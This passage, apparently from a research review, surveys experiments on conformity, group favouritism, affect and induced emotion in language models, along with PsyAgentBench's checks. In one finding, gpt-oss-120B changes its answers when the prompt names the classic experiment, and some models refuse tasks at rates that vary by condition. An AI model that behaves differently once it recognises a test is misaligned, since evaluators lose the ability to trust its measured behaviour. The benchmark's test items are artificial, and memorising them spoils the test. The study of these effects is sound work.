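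Models released in 2026 still follow a group when its answer is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the gap in a sentence 100 times. For a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word was "relentless". Each model then chose between its most frequent word and another candidate, with two unrelated words as fillers. It made this choice alone, and again after up to ten other participants had all picked whichever of the two candidates it chose less often.

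| The word paired with the model's favourite | Average shift towards the group, ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often used itself | 49 points |
| A word it never used, close in meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never used, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never used, very different in meaning | 0 points |

When the group gave a word the model often used itself, the average shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These sentences have no single correct answer, so accepting a plausible alternative isn't a mistake. The models didn't follow the group in the last row, which is the closest to Asch's obviously wrong lines. The experiment covered only ten sentences and used no personas.

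### Secret and named ballots

A question without a right answer can help isolate normative influence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had models vote on whether a group of 20 should display a banana or an apple. In one version, they told the model that it privately preferred the apple and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the banana. They then told it either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see each person's vote. The colleagues' opinions carry the same information in both cases, so a difference in how the model votes comes from whether others will see its vote.

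When there were four colleagues, four of the six models switched more often if the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the names but switched far more often when the vote would also count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of the changes. In a separate comparison, the prompt said the colleagues had seen the room's wall colour and lighting. This made five of the six models more likely to follow them, as informational influence predicts.

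The design is good, but the evidence comes from one trivial decision. Most of the models also ran at or near a temperature of zero, where they pick the most probable token almost every time, so 120 repetitions add little to the first. The performance review is harder to interpret than the ballot because an employee could rationally vote for the banana to protect her review.

### Larger majorities and single allies

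As with people, adding more peers eventually makes little further difference to models. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, the average shift grew as the number of other participants rose to five, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. CogMir found little difference between seven people and 49 for most models.

In BenchForm, the size of the majority mattered more than the length of the discussion. Under the Doubt protocol, Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six agents to three. Cutting the earlier rounds from five to one lowered the rate only to about 62%. Under the Trust protocol, the same cut in rounds lowered it from 44.4% to 33.9%.

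Models differ most from people in how they respond to an ally. When one other person gave the correct answer, most of Asch's participants stopped following the group, but an ally often doesn't reduce a model's conformity and can increase it. When one of CogMir's seven people answered an easy question correctly, Mixtral 8x7B followed the wrong majority 36.2% of the time, up from 1.0% when all seven were wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that a unanimous wrong answer looks like a trick to the model, while a little disagreement makes the group more believable. If so, Mixtral resisted unanimous groups because the set-up was artificial. However, Soffer and colleagues cite a study of visual tasks in which even a few correct peers reduced conformity.

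### Peers from the same group

People conform more to their own group than to other groups. Dominic Abrams and colleagues found in 1990 that people went along with an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another. Soffer and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 12 open models, with tasks ranging from line lengths to science questions. Seven peers always gave the same wrong answer. The prompt assigned the model to a group in one of three ways: by an arbitrary colour (blue or green), as AI rather than human, or by its own model family rather than GPT.

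| Who gives the wrong answer | People | Models, answer only | Models, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers with no stated group | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The same group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Another group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The gap in conformity between the same group and another group runs in the same direction in people and models, but it is 50 points in people and 9 in models. The models' gap nearly disappears when they reason first. The comparison is rough, because the models' figures average nine tasks. The arbitrary colours reduced conformity to the other group the most, to 4.2%. Models didn't discount human peers in the same way. They followed a wrong human majority 11.8% of the time, which isn't significantly different from 13.3%.

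Group membership also changes the effect of an ally. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct ally from the same group made no difference, but a correct ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. A persona's group membership could therefore cancel out the drop in conformity that a tester expects from an ally.

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B full personas rather than just group labels, and varied how closely their peers resembled them. On a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o's error rate rose by 20.1 points when a similar persona suggested a wrong answer and by 14.2 points when a dissimilar one did. Most of the effect thus came from being shown any wrong answer, and similarity added about six points. Similarity mattered more when the model was shown both peers' answers at once and only one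 was right. With the most contrasting pairs, GPT-4o scored 87% if the similar peer had the right answer and 58% if the dissimilar peer did.

Lei and colleagues call this in-group favouritism, and it weakened when they hid the peers' descriptions. But a description can also indicate what a peer knows. In one of their sample prompts, the model plays a software engineer who hears from a data scientist and an artist. The engineer would have good reason to trust the data scientist over the artist on a technical question, but not on the sample's actual question, the capital of France. To separate favouritism from trust in expertise, a tester could make the peers similar only in irrelevant ways, such as their home town, or state that both are equally accurate.

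### Culture, age and personality

If models conform as people did in Bond and Smith's results, a persona from a collectivist country should conform more, but none of the experiments above tests this. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* describes earlier simulated debates between people from different cultures, in which knowing who the other participants were could change a model's opinion before the discussion began. This is evidence that identities matter, but it doesn't establish that models conform more when they play people from collectivist countries.

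Age also needs a separate test. Monisha Pasupathi found in 1999 that older adults conformed less than younger ones, so a tester could check whether a 75-year-old persona conforms less than an otherwise identical 25-year-old one.

Personality has a large effect on conformity, at least when the prompt describes it bluntly. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, in which gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named Asch's experiment, also tested an agreeable persona. When the prompt named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B followed the majority on 0.4% of trials without the persona and 46.2% with it. But the prompt described the persona as someone who "values group harmony highly", which comes close to telling the model what to do, as "You are impatient" does in a discounting test.

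### What reduces conformity

Weng and colleagues tried two remedies on BenchForm. The first replaced the standard opening instruction with one describing an independent thinker. To test it, they took the problems each model solved when answering alone and measured the share it still solved under both the Trust and Doubt protocols. This share rose from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama 3 70B and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2 72B.

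The second remedy asked the model to double-check its answer. Under the Trust protocol, this cut Llama's conformity rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen's from 30.5% to 45.0%, because Qwen often switched from its own answer to the majority's when double-checking.

Reasoning before answering halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. They also cite work in which reasoning made models less likely to accept a correct majority, so a lower conformity rate doesn't always mean better use of other people's answers. To reduce group loyalty bias, Lei and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge each answer on its merits, whoever gave it. This worked better than two longer procedures.

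The main version of a persona test should leave out such instructions because they could hide the trait's effect. A second version that lets the model reason first would show whether the effect remains.

### A school where nobody disagreed

The ballot experiment suggests a way to test whether a life experience makes a persona more eager to fit in. Suppose the persona is a warehouse clerk asked which of two parcels is heavier, and the parcels are labelled 6.2 kg and 6.8 kg. Three colleagues have read the labels separately, and all choose the 6.2 kg parcel. According to the prompt, each colleague is right 70% of the time. The clerk answers either in secret or in front of them.

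One prompt includes the sentence "At school, your classmates mocked anyone who disagreed with them." The control prompt instead includes "At school, your classmates wore green jumpers." Neither sentence describes how the clerk behaves now. The percentages are invented.

| | Wrong when alone | Wrong after the colleagues, in secret | Wrong after the colleagues, in front of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green jumpers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
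| Mockery | 1% | 5% | 16% |

The clerk makes errors 1% of the time when working alone, so she has good reason to be 99% sure of her answer. After hearing from three such colleagues, she should still be about 89% sure, so following them is a mistake in both versions. Answering in public rather than in secret raises the control persona's error rate by 2 percentage points and the other persona's by 11, so the mockery adds 9 points to normative influence. The mockery barely changes how much the persona relies on the colleagues' answers as information, since the two personas' error rates in secret differ by only one point. With 400 runs in each condition, the margin of error on the 9-point difference is about 5 points.

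A strong model may never choose the lighter parcel, regardless of the persona's school experiences. In that case, the tester can switch to a question of taste, such as the choice of fruit, and tell the model that the colleagues have no information that it lacks.

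## Testing choices driven by feeling

The feeling that influences a decision can be about the option itself, as when a buyer trusts the roof because they love the house. Psychologists call this integral affect. Incidental affect comes from something unrelated, as when a frightening drive to the viewing makes the buyer cautious about any house. To test for integral affect, a tester changes how appealing an option is and checks whether other judgements about it change too, while a test for incidental affect changes the mood and keeps the option the same.

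### Liking a technology and judging it safe

People who think a technology is useful tend to think it is safe. In reality, usefulness and safety often aren't linked this way, and things with little benefit are rarely very dangerous, because people would ban them. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people base both judgements on one overall feeling.

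In their first experiment, 54 students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and surfing. About half the students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. With two extreme items excluded, the average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was -0.45 under time pressure and -0.33 without it, a difference that was only borderline significant. The effect was clearer for some items, such as alcoholic drinks, for which the correlation across students was -0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

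The second experiment tested whether changing people's judgement of either risk or benefit also changes the other. The researchers asked 213 American students to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then gave them a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each and asked again. After a text about nuclear power's good safety record, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale. The benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits. Individual students' ratings were less predictable than the averages. The texts moved the targeted rating as intended in half of the trials, and in 45% of those the other rating also moved as predicted.

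*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Its results provide a much better human baseline for testing language models.

| What people read | Judgement the text left out | Average change, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | -1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
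| The benefit is high | Risk | -0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | -0.14 |

Three of the four changes match the affect heuristic's predictions. In the last condition, the heuristic predicts a rise in perceived risk that did not appear. A model that reproduced the human pattern should not show that rise either, so one that showed the predicted effect in all four conditions might be following the textbook account.

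Neither experiment measured feelings directly. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", which would produce the same link without any feeling.

### A coating for water pipes

A test on a model should use an invented technology, because training data contains a great deal about nuclear power and probably covers these experiments too. For example, the model could play a town councillor who reads about a new coating for water pipes and rates its health risk from 1 to 10. One prompt mentions only the coating's colour, and another says that it halves the water lost through leaks. Half the prompts also state that engineers have found no relation between how well such coatings stop leaks and how safe they are.

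| What the prompt says about the coating | Risk, no statement about independence | Risk, benefit and safety stated to be independent |
|---|---|---|
| It is grey | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| It halves leaks | 4.1 | 4.7 |

Without the statement, news of the benefit lowers the risk rating by 0.9 points. Some of that drop could be sensible inference, because a company that makes an effective coating may also be careful about safety. The statement removes this reason, so the 0.3-point drop that remains when it is included is the better measure of bias. After the rating, the tester should also ask the model whether the leak figure reveals anything about safety, because a model that answers yes has missed the statement.

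The human participants received no such statement, so the 0.9 is the figure to compare with their 0.62. They also rated each technology twice, before and after reading. A model that can see its first rating may just repeat it, and collecting the two ratings in separate conversations avoids this.

To test whether feeling explains any of the remaining 0.3 points, the tester can ask how many of 100,000 residents will fall ill in a year, which avoids the word "risky" and its sense of "bad". In another version, the tester changes the coating's appeal without adding useful information, for example by saying that it smells of fresh bread or of rotten eggs while it dries, because of an ingredient that the prompt describes as harmless. If the rotten-egg coating gets a higher estimate of illness, the benefit can't be the reason.

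A tester can roughly imitate time pressure by comparing a model's one-word answers with answers that follow written reasoning. There is no close equivalent, because telling a model to hurry does not shorten its computation. If the link between benefit and risk works as a shortcut, it should be stronger in the one-word answers.

### Asking how an outcome would feel

A more direct approach is to ask the model how good or bad each option feels and see whether its choices follow those ratings. Marks and Vollberg (2026) did this in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, using gains and losses from £0.20 to £12. The models rated how each outcome would feel, from -50 to +50, and separately chose between gambles and sure amounts.

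When each outcome had its own prompt, the ratings hardly depended on the amount. The researchers fitted a power function, in which feeling is proportional to the amount raised to an exponent, so an exponent of 1 means that ten times the money produces ten times the feeling. The nine chat models had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. Ten times the money therefore raised the fitted rating by about 2% at the lowest exponent and somewhat more than doubled it at the highest. Eight of the nine also rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rate the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash gave large gains the top rating of 50 and large losses only about -25.

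GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 also rated all the outcomes together in one prompt. Their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, meaning that their ratings of feeling were almost proportional to the amount of money. A model can therefore appear insensitive to amounts when the prompt doesn't let it compare them.

A formula built from each model's own feeling ratings did not reliably predict its choices better than formulas built from the amounts of money. Five of the nine models took the gamble on at least 94% of the trials where it had the higher expected value (average payoff), and the preference for gains largely disappeared. So a persona's description of an option as thrilling is not enough to show that the thrill affects its choice.

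### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

People who judge by feeling may neglect quantity, because they picture one suffering animal and feel much the same however many animals are suffering. In the 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

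Recent models mostly pass a similar test. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), models advised a person on whether to vote for a tax that would benefit a watershed, the land that drains into one river. Willingness to pay responded to the amount of benefit in all but one comparison, and that exception, from Claude Haiku 4.5, was within the noise. Varying the geographical scale produced more failures. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every scored comparison, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued a whole region below the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons.

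This kind of result is informative only if the model also responds to cost, because a model that always answers yes will look insensitive to scale whatever the reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the person earned $75,000. The failures of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o may have a related cause, since both voted yes to their own watershed at almost any price. That could reflect strong attachment to a local place or a habit of endorsing whatever sounds good for the user's community.

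In a persona test, each quantity should go in a separate prompt, just as Desvousges asked a separate group about each one. If all three were listed together, the model could compare them, and that kind of comparison made the feeling ratings in Marks and Vollberg's experiment proportional to quantity.

### One named child

In a related bias, the identified-victim effect, people respond more strongly to one named person in need than to statistics about many. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on data visualisation, describes an experiment in which people who saw statistics alongside an identified victim donated less than those who saw the victim alone, and only slightly more than those who saw only the statistics.

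There seem to be few published tests of whether models show this effect themselves. *BAIT* (2026) includes it in a benchmark of news texts, but tests whether a model can spot the wording that triggers the bias in a reader, which a model could do without being swayed. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models show a stronger "virtuous victim" effect than people, where someone is credited with better moral character because they have been wronged. This suggests that victims influence models' judgements, but the study does not compare one victim with many.

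The human experiment is easy to adapt. The persona has €100 and decides how much to give to a children's hospital. One prompt describes a seven-year-old patient called Emma, another gives the number of children who have her illness each year (4,000), and a third includes both. All three include the number of children each €100 helps. If the model gives more after the first prompt than after the second, the extra detail in Emma's story could be the reason. The first and third prompts make a better comparison, because both include her story and learning that the problem is larger is no reason to give less. Before using the amounts, the tester should check that the model doesn't donate the full €100 every time.

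### Fear and anger

Research on incidental affect once sorted feelings mainly into positive and negative, according to *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, a manuscript on replicating Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner's well-known 2001 experiments. Those experiments showed that this division was too crude. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but fearful people judged risks pessimistically and preferred safe options, while angry people were more optimistic and took more risks. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparks of Rationality* that later meta-analyses support this pattern, though the effects vary by task.

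Anger is a useful control when testing a model for fear. If a frightening story and an infuriating story both make a persona cautious, the model is probably reacting to unpleasantness in general.

Suppose the persona is a postman who chooses between €50 for certain and a 50% chance of €120. The prompt first describes his previous evening, which has nothing to do with the money.

| Text before the choice | Takes the gamble |
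|---|---|
| He waited for a late bus and read the timetable. | 60% |
| A lorry skidded towards him and stopped a metre away. | 52% |
| A driver soaked him on purpose and drove off laughing. | 66% |
| "You feel very afraid." | 4% |

The story about the lorry lowers the rate of gambling by 8 percentage points and the one about the laughing driver raises it by 6, which matches the human pattern. With 400 runs for each text, the margin of error on the 8-point difference is about 7 points, nearly as large as the difference itself, so the tester would want more runs or more stories. Neither story should change what the money is worth to him. A story about losing his job would change it, and caution would then be sensible.

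The last line of the prompt names the emotion, so the model's choice looks more like obedience to that word than an effect of feeling. To check, the tester can raise the prize from €120 to €200 and then €400. A frightened person gambles less often than a calm one but still finds a larger prize more tempting, so a model that refuses to gamble at every prize is probably just responding to the word.

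### Emotion by prompt and by steering

In January 2026, Tak and colleagues published the largest comparison of this kind. They tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, and concentrated on Qwen3-4B. They induced emotions by prompting and by steering. In the prompting method, they told the model to pretend to feel an emotion, such as fear, and gave examples of how a person in that state talks. In the steering method, they left the prompt unchanged and used directions they had derived from texts labelled by emotion.

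In the main task, the model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was between 15% lower and 15% higher. With reasoning on and no emotion prompted, Qwen3-4B almost always chose the option that paid more on average. When the prompt called for fear, even mild fear, it hardly ever gambled at any payoff in the range. When the prompt called for anger, it gambled even when the gamble paid less on average. Steering the model towards fear reduced gambling less than prompting did, and the model still gambled more often as the average payoff rose.

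The researchers summarised the effect of fear with an exponent for the value of money, as in Marks and Vollberg's power function. Stronger steering lowered the exponent smoothly from about 0.95 to about 0.8. A model that weighs probabilities accurately would need a 50% chance of about $104 to give up a sure $50 if its exponent were 0.95, and a 50% chance of about $119 if it were 0.8.

The other tasks gave a mixed picture. These are results for Qwen3-4B with reasoning on.

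| Task | Effect of the emotion in people | Prompted | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip with a gain and a loss | Fear makes losses weigh more | Rejects every gamble | Losses weigh up to about 1.5 times as much as gains |
| Known or unknown odds | Sadness weakens the preference for known odds | Preference grows slightly | Preference weakens |
| Deciding on welfare payments | Anger lowers them | No clear change | Anger raises them |
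| Splitting money with a stranger | Sadness increases giving | Giving increases | Giving increases |

Steering looks more human in the first two rows, but its effects were smaller and less consistent across tasks and models. Across all the tasks together, prompting moved Qwen3-4B's choices more strongly in the human direction. Measuring only direction can make a method look better than it is, though, because a model that rejects every gamble has moved in the human direction but no longer behaves like a person.

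Some of the models' agreement with people may also come from training on text about human experiments. The models rejected unfair offers more often under induced sadness or disgust, as people do, and Tak and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how often texts describe that experiment. The welfare result is harder to explain that way, since it contradicts the published human finding. For that result, they suggest that their anger direction may have mixed personal anger with moral outrage on behalf of the poor.

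### What reasoning changes

Tak and colleagues also checked whether the models' preferences were coherent. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and swapping the order of two options should not change its choice. Models with reasoning turned on did better on these checks, and inducing an emotion lowered their scores only modestly.

Reasoning also made the models more responsive to emotion. With reasoning off, many models took the gamble about equally often whether it was good or bad. When they reasoned, their choices followed the payoffs, and the induced emotions shifted those choices more consistently in the same direction as in humans. For instance, steering towards anger tended to increase blame and punishment in legal cases when reasoning was on, but turning reasoning off weakened, removed or reversed this effect in some models.

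One explanation is that a model has to understand a gamble before fear can change its response. But much of the effect seems to come from the reasoning itself. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B while it reasoned but not while it wrote its answer, its choices shifted about as much as before. Testers therefore can't assume that reasoning weakens every bias, although it often reduced conformity.

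Contrary to prediction, neither anger nor sadness reliably affected Qwen3-4B's judgements about accused students and employees. In people, anger increases reliance on stereotypes and sadness reduces it. The researchers suggest that the model may have made few snap judgements because it reasoned in every condition, or that safety training had already weakened the stereotypes.

### Sadness and delayed rewards

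Sadness makes people less willing to wait for money. Tak and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models by offering them a smaller sum soon or a larger one up to 180 days later. Most of the models did not discount delayed rewards as expected, even before emotion was introduced. Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for longer waits, which is the reverse of discounting, while the larger Qwen3-8B did require more money for longer waits. Sadness did not consistently correct the pattern in the other models, and there is little point in testing whether it makes a model more impatient if the model doesn't require more money to wait longer.

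Researchers could also use the experiment's existing data to test for present bias, because some questions offered the same two sums today and in 14 days, and others offered them in 14 and 28 days. The published analysis does not report any reversals between the two because it pools the choices by the length of the extra wait.

### Is an emotional prompt just an instruction?

A prompt that tells a model to feel afraid may work exactly like one that tells it to avoid risk. Qwen3-8B's written reasoning supports this. When offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow without an emotion prompt, the model answered that it was indifferent. With a fear prompt, it first wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be a frightened human, then reasoned about what such a person would do and chose the $100. It was applying a common belief about fear, and a persona prompt can likewise lead a model to apply a common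 belief about poverty.

The steering results are the best reply to this objection. Steering the model towards fear made it more cautious even though it received no instruction about emotion, and the size of the shift depended on the strength of the steering. The model's internal activations must therefore contain some link between fear and caution that doesn't require a prompt to act frightened.

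That reply is limited because a direction derived from frightened texts might also carry caution itself, since frightened people write about avoiding things. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) used directions derived from Gemma-2-9B's own risky choices, with no emotion involved, to change how the model gambled. Steering of this kind also changed how risky the model rated real activities, such as cheating in an exam. A shift in gambling therefore doesn't show that fear caused it. A fear direction should also change other judgements that fear affects in people, and a direction for caution alone should not reproduce all of those changes.

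Strong steering can also damage the model's understanding of the task. When Qwen3-8B was steered towards fear and given the $100 and $105 question, it wrote that it was shaking, lost track of what it had to decide and raised the possibility that it should name the worse option. It then chose the $100, as it had under the fear prompt, but it would be a mistake to count this as impatience caused by fear. Qwen3-4B's gambles also depended less on the payoff at high steering strengths.

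Steering shows that a model's choices can shift without an instruction, but this doesn't resolve the doubt about the prompted results, because the prompted model's reasoning still refers to an instruction. Researchers should report steering and prompting results separately, and give an extreme prompted effect less weight than a moderate one that still varies with the stakes.

### Scenes that never name the emotion

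A scene that suggests an emotion without naming it is closer to a life history than either method. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models write a short scene that implied happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety and was meant to provoke it. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties, and the other two pay $50 a draw and make a profit.

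The researchers first had six models rate the scenes for pleasantness and intensity. Two models gave overlapping ratings for anger and sadness, so the researchers left those two out of the main experiment. It used the other four, all small open models, with 18 runs per condition.

On average, emotion made no significant difference to how well the models played. By contrast, in the human study the researchers used as their baseline, happy people improved sharply early in the game and sad people more gradually. Anger had some effects in particular set-ups. When GPT-oss-20b had done badly in the first 20 draws, it was less likely to switch to better decks with an angry scene in its context. In the simplest set-up, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 draws sooner but made GPT-oss-20b settle later. The researchers looked for these effects after finding no general pattern, and with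 so many combinations of model and set-up, a few differences could arise by chance.

Earlier work found stronger effects. In 2023, Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues reported that inducing anxiety in a model increased its exploration in a simple gambling game and its bias. That result came from an older generation of models and may not hold for newer ones. In 2025, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues found that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire, which does not measure choices.

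The difference between Ho and colleagues' results and those of Tak and colleagues suggests that naming an emotion accounts for much of a prompt's effect, but doesn't prove it, because the experiments used different tasks and mostly different models. Running the postman's gamble with all three methods on one model would settle the question.

### Frightening and fortunate pasts

A traumatic history differs from a bad mood. Someone who lived through a house fire at nine may be calm today and still react more strongly to a new fright. None of the experiments above gave a persona such a history. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) comes closest, but it places accounts of childhood adversity and serious illness in a model's stored notes about its user, so the history belongs to the person the model is advising.

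One of its accounts describes a user who had an alcoholic father, learned to recognise warning signs of his moods, and avoided being at home. A tester who borrowed this text for a persona should remove the last two details, because they describe a cautious person.

The prompt can also give the postman a past. In one version his family escaped from a house fire when he was nine, and in the control version their front door was green. Each version includes either the late bus or the skidding lorry. Suppose the lorry lowers the rate of gambling from 60% to 52% for the control persona and from 55% to 40% for the one who survived the fire. The fire then makes the persona 5 percentage points less likely to gamble after the late bus and increases the lorry's effect by 7 points, from 8 to 15. The margin of error on those 7 points is about 10 points with 400 runs in each condition and about 6 with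 1,000.

A fortunate past needs to be chosen with the same care. If the postman once won a large raffle, the model may assume that he has savings or enjoys gambling, and either assumption would make him take the €120 gamble more often without any change in mood. A childhood of happy summers by the sea is a better choice, provided the prompt gives both personas the same savings.

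## Checking that the model is not reacting to the test itself

Textbooks describe famous psychology experiments and their results in detail, and many of these descriptions are probably in a language model's training data. A model that gives the biased answer in one of these experiments may have a general tendency towards that bias. But it may also have recognised the experiment and answered as a participant is supposed to, or repeated a memorised answer. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the classic version of the experiment alone.

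Familiarity with a test can also hide a bias. Textbooks both describe the mistake and explain it, so a model may avoid it for the same reason a psychology student would.

Memorisation is a known problem in tests of knowledge. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* cites work in which researchers rewrote the answers in multiple-choice exams so that models could not rely on memorised wording, and accuracy fell by 57% on average.

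Four checks help to rule out these false effects:

1. Run the test with and without the experiment's name in the prompt.
2. Run both the textbook task and a new task with the same structure.
3. Vary the wording, the labels of the options and their order.
4. Count refusals as results, and compare how often they occur in each condition.

A new task can be very similar to the published one. Kirby's discounting questionnaire offers $31 today or $85 in 7 days, and a model may have seen that item alongside commentary on what impatient people choose. An offer of $36 today or $99 in 7 days has the same switching point, a discount rate k of about 0.25, but the model is less likely to have seen it.

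### The design of PsyAgentBench

The most thorough use of these checks so far is PsyAgentBench, a benchmark Joy Bose released in August 2026 and describes in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. It contains 41,904 trials from seven experiments, two of which did not work as intended.

Each experiment has a named and a blind condition. In the named condition, the prompt might describe the task as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. The blind prompt presents the same task as routine work, without psychological vocabulary.

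Each experiment also has a textbook version and a new version. In the new versions, for example, strings of invented symbols replace Asch's lines, and a fictional logistics failure replaces the famous disease outbreak problem. Bose wrote the new material to overlap as little as possible with likely training data, though nobody can confirm that it is absent from that data.

Finally, the model answers with no persona, an agreeable persona that values group harmony, or a disagreeable persona that is sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others.

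The table shows the results of four experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which was given no persona. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| | People | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | New, blind | New, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: follows a wrong majority | 37 | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Anchoring: how far an estimate moves with a suggested number | 49 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 101 |
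| Framing: extra choices of the safe option when the prompt describes gains | 50 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Sunk cost: extra decisions to continue after money has been spent | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Conformity in response to a name

When the prompt left out the experiment's name, gpt-oss-120B ignored the majority and chose the correct line every time. When the prompt included the name, the model followed the majority more than twice as often as people do. In some of its answers it gave the correct length and then went along with the group anyway, so it had not misread the lines. A tester who ran only one version would conclude either that the model is extremely conformist or that it doesn't conform at all.

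The name alone had no effect on the two Llama models in the experiment, which followed the majority less than 1% of the time. Adding the agreeable persona changed this:

| Named condition, agreeable persona | Textbook lines | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96.7% | 85.8% |

On the textbook task, Llama 3.3 70B behaved much like Asch's participants but conformed slightly more. Its conformity almost disappeared on the new symbols, as expected if the model was recalling the results of Asch's experiment. gpt-oss-120B still showed most of its conformity on the symbols, so recall of the original lines can't be the main explanation for that model. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Llama models had error rates of up to 10% on the symbols when they answered alone, while gpt-oss-120B made almost no errors. But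 harder tasks usually increase conformity, so the extra difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models fundamentally cannot simulate people in scenarios too far from their training data. The Llama result fits that argument, and the gpt-oss result fits it less well. Neither result is decisive, because the human figures come from the original experiments. Without people's answers to the invented symbols, we don't know how large the effect should be on the new task.

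### Anchoring, framing and sunk cost

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move toward a number mentioned beforehand. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B gave the answer it had learned, regardless of the suggested number. On questions about invented quantities, it gave roughly the suggested number. Naming the experiment made little difference to either result.

The second result is not necessarily a bias. Nobody can know the price of an invented commodity, so the number in the prompt is the only information available, and using it is reasonable. People differ from the model when they have only partial knowledge of the answer, because they still rely partly on the anchor. Testing for this would require questions about which the model has some knowledge but not much, and PsyAgentBench doesn't include any.

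Framing is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. In the disease problem, people choose a programme that is certain to save 200 of 600 patients over a gamble, but choose the gamble when the same programme is described as letting 400 die. In the blind condition, gpt-oss-120B took the safe option almost every time in both versions. When the prompt named the experiment, it took the safe option in 99.4% of gain trials and 37.5% of loss trials.

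The effect was larger on the new scenario than on the disease problem. If the model were recalling the published percentages, the familiar problem should have produced the larger effect. The model may still have learned that framing experiments produce a gap between responses to gain and loss framings, and applied this to the new scenario. A new task therefore rules out recall of a particular result, but not knowledge of what an experiment is supposed to show.

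The disagreeable persona reversed the named effect, to -32 points on the disease problem and -46 on the new scenario. It also changed the blind condition, where the model took the safe option only about half the time under either description. A tester who compared the personas on only one version, such as the loss version, could have mistaken this general change for a difference in the framing effect.

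The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent on it. gpt-oss-120B showed no such effect in any condition, which Bose treats as the clearest departure from human behaviour in the benchmark. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the prompts may have led the model to stop the project regardless of past spending. The difference between the prompts with and without the earlier spending was exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions, which is very unlikely unless the model gave the same decision nearly every time. In the prompts, the project had poor prospects and stopping was more cost-effective. If the model always stopped for those reasons, past spending could have had little effect on its decision. A project with uncertain prospects would be a better test.

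### Refusals that change the sample

The fifth experiment places people in meaningless groups, such as those who prefer the painter Klee and those who prefer Kandinsky, and asks them to divide points between members of both. People tend to favour their own group. gpt-oss-120B often declined to divide the points at all, and the share of refusals depended heavily on the condition:

| Refusals | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
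|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook groups, blind | 14.4% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Textbook groups, named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Coin-flip groups, blind | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Coin-flip groups, named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

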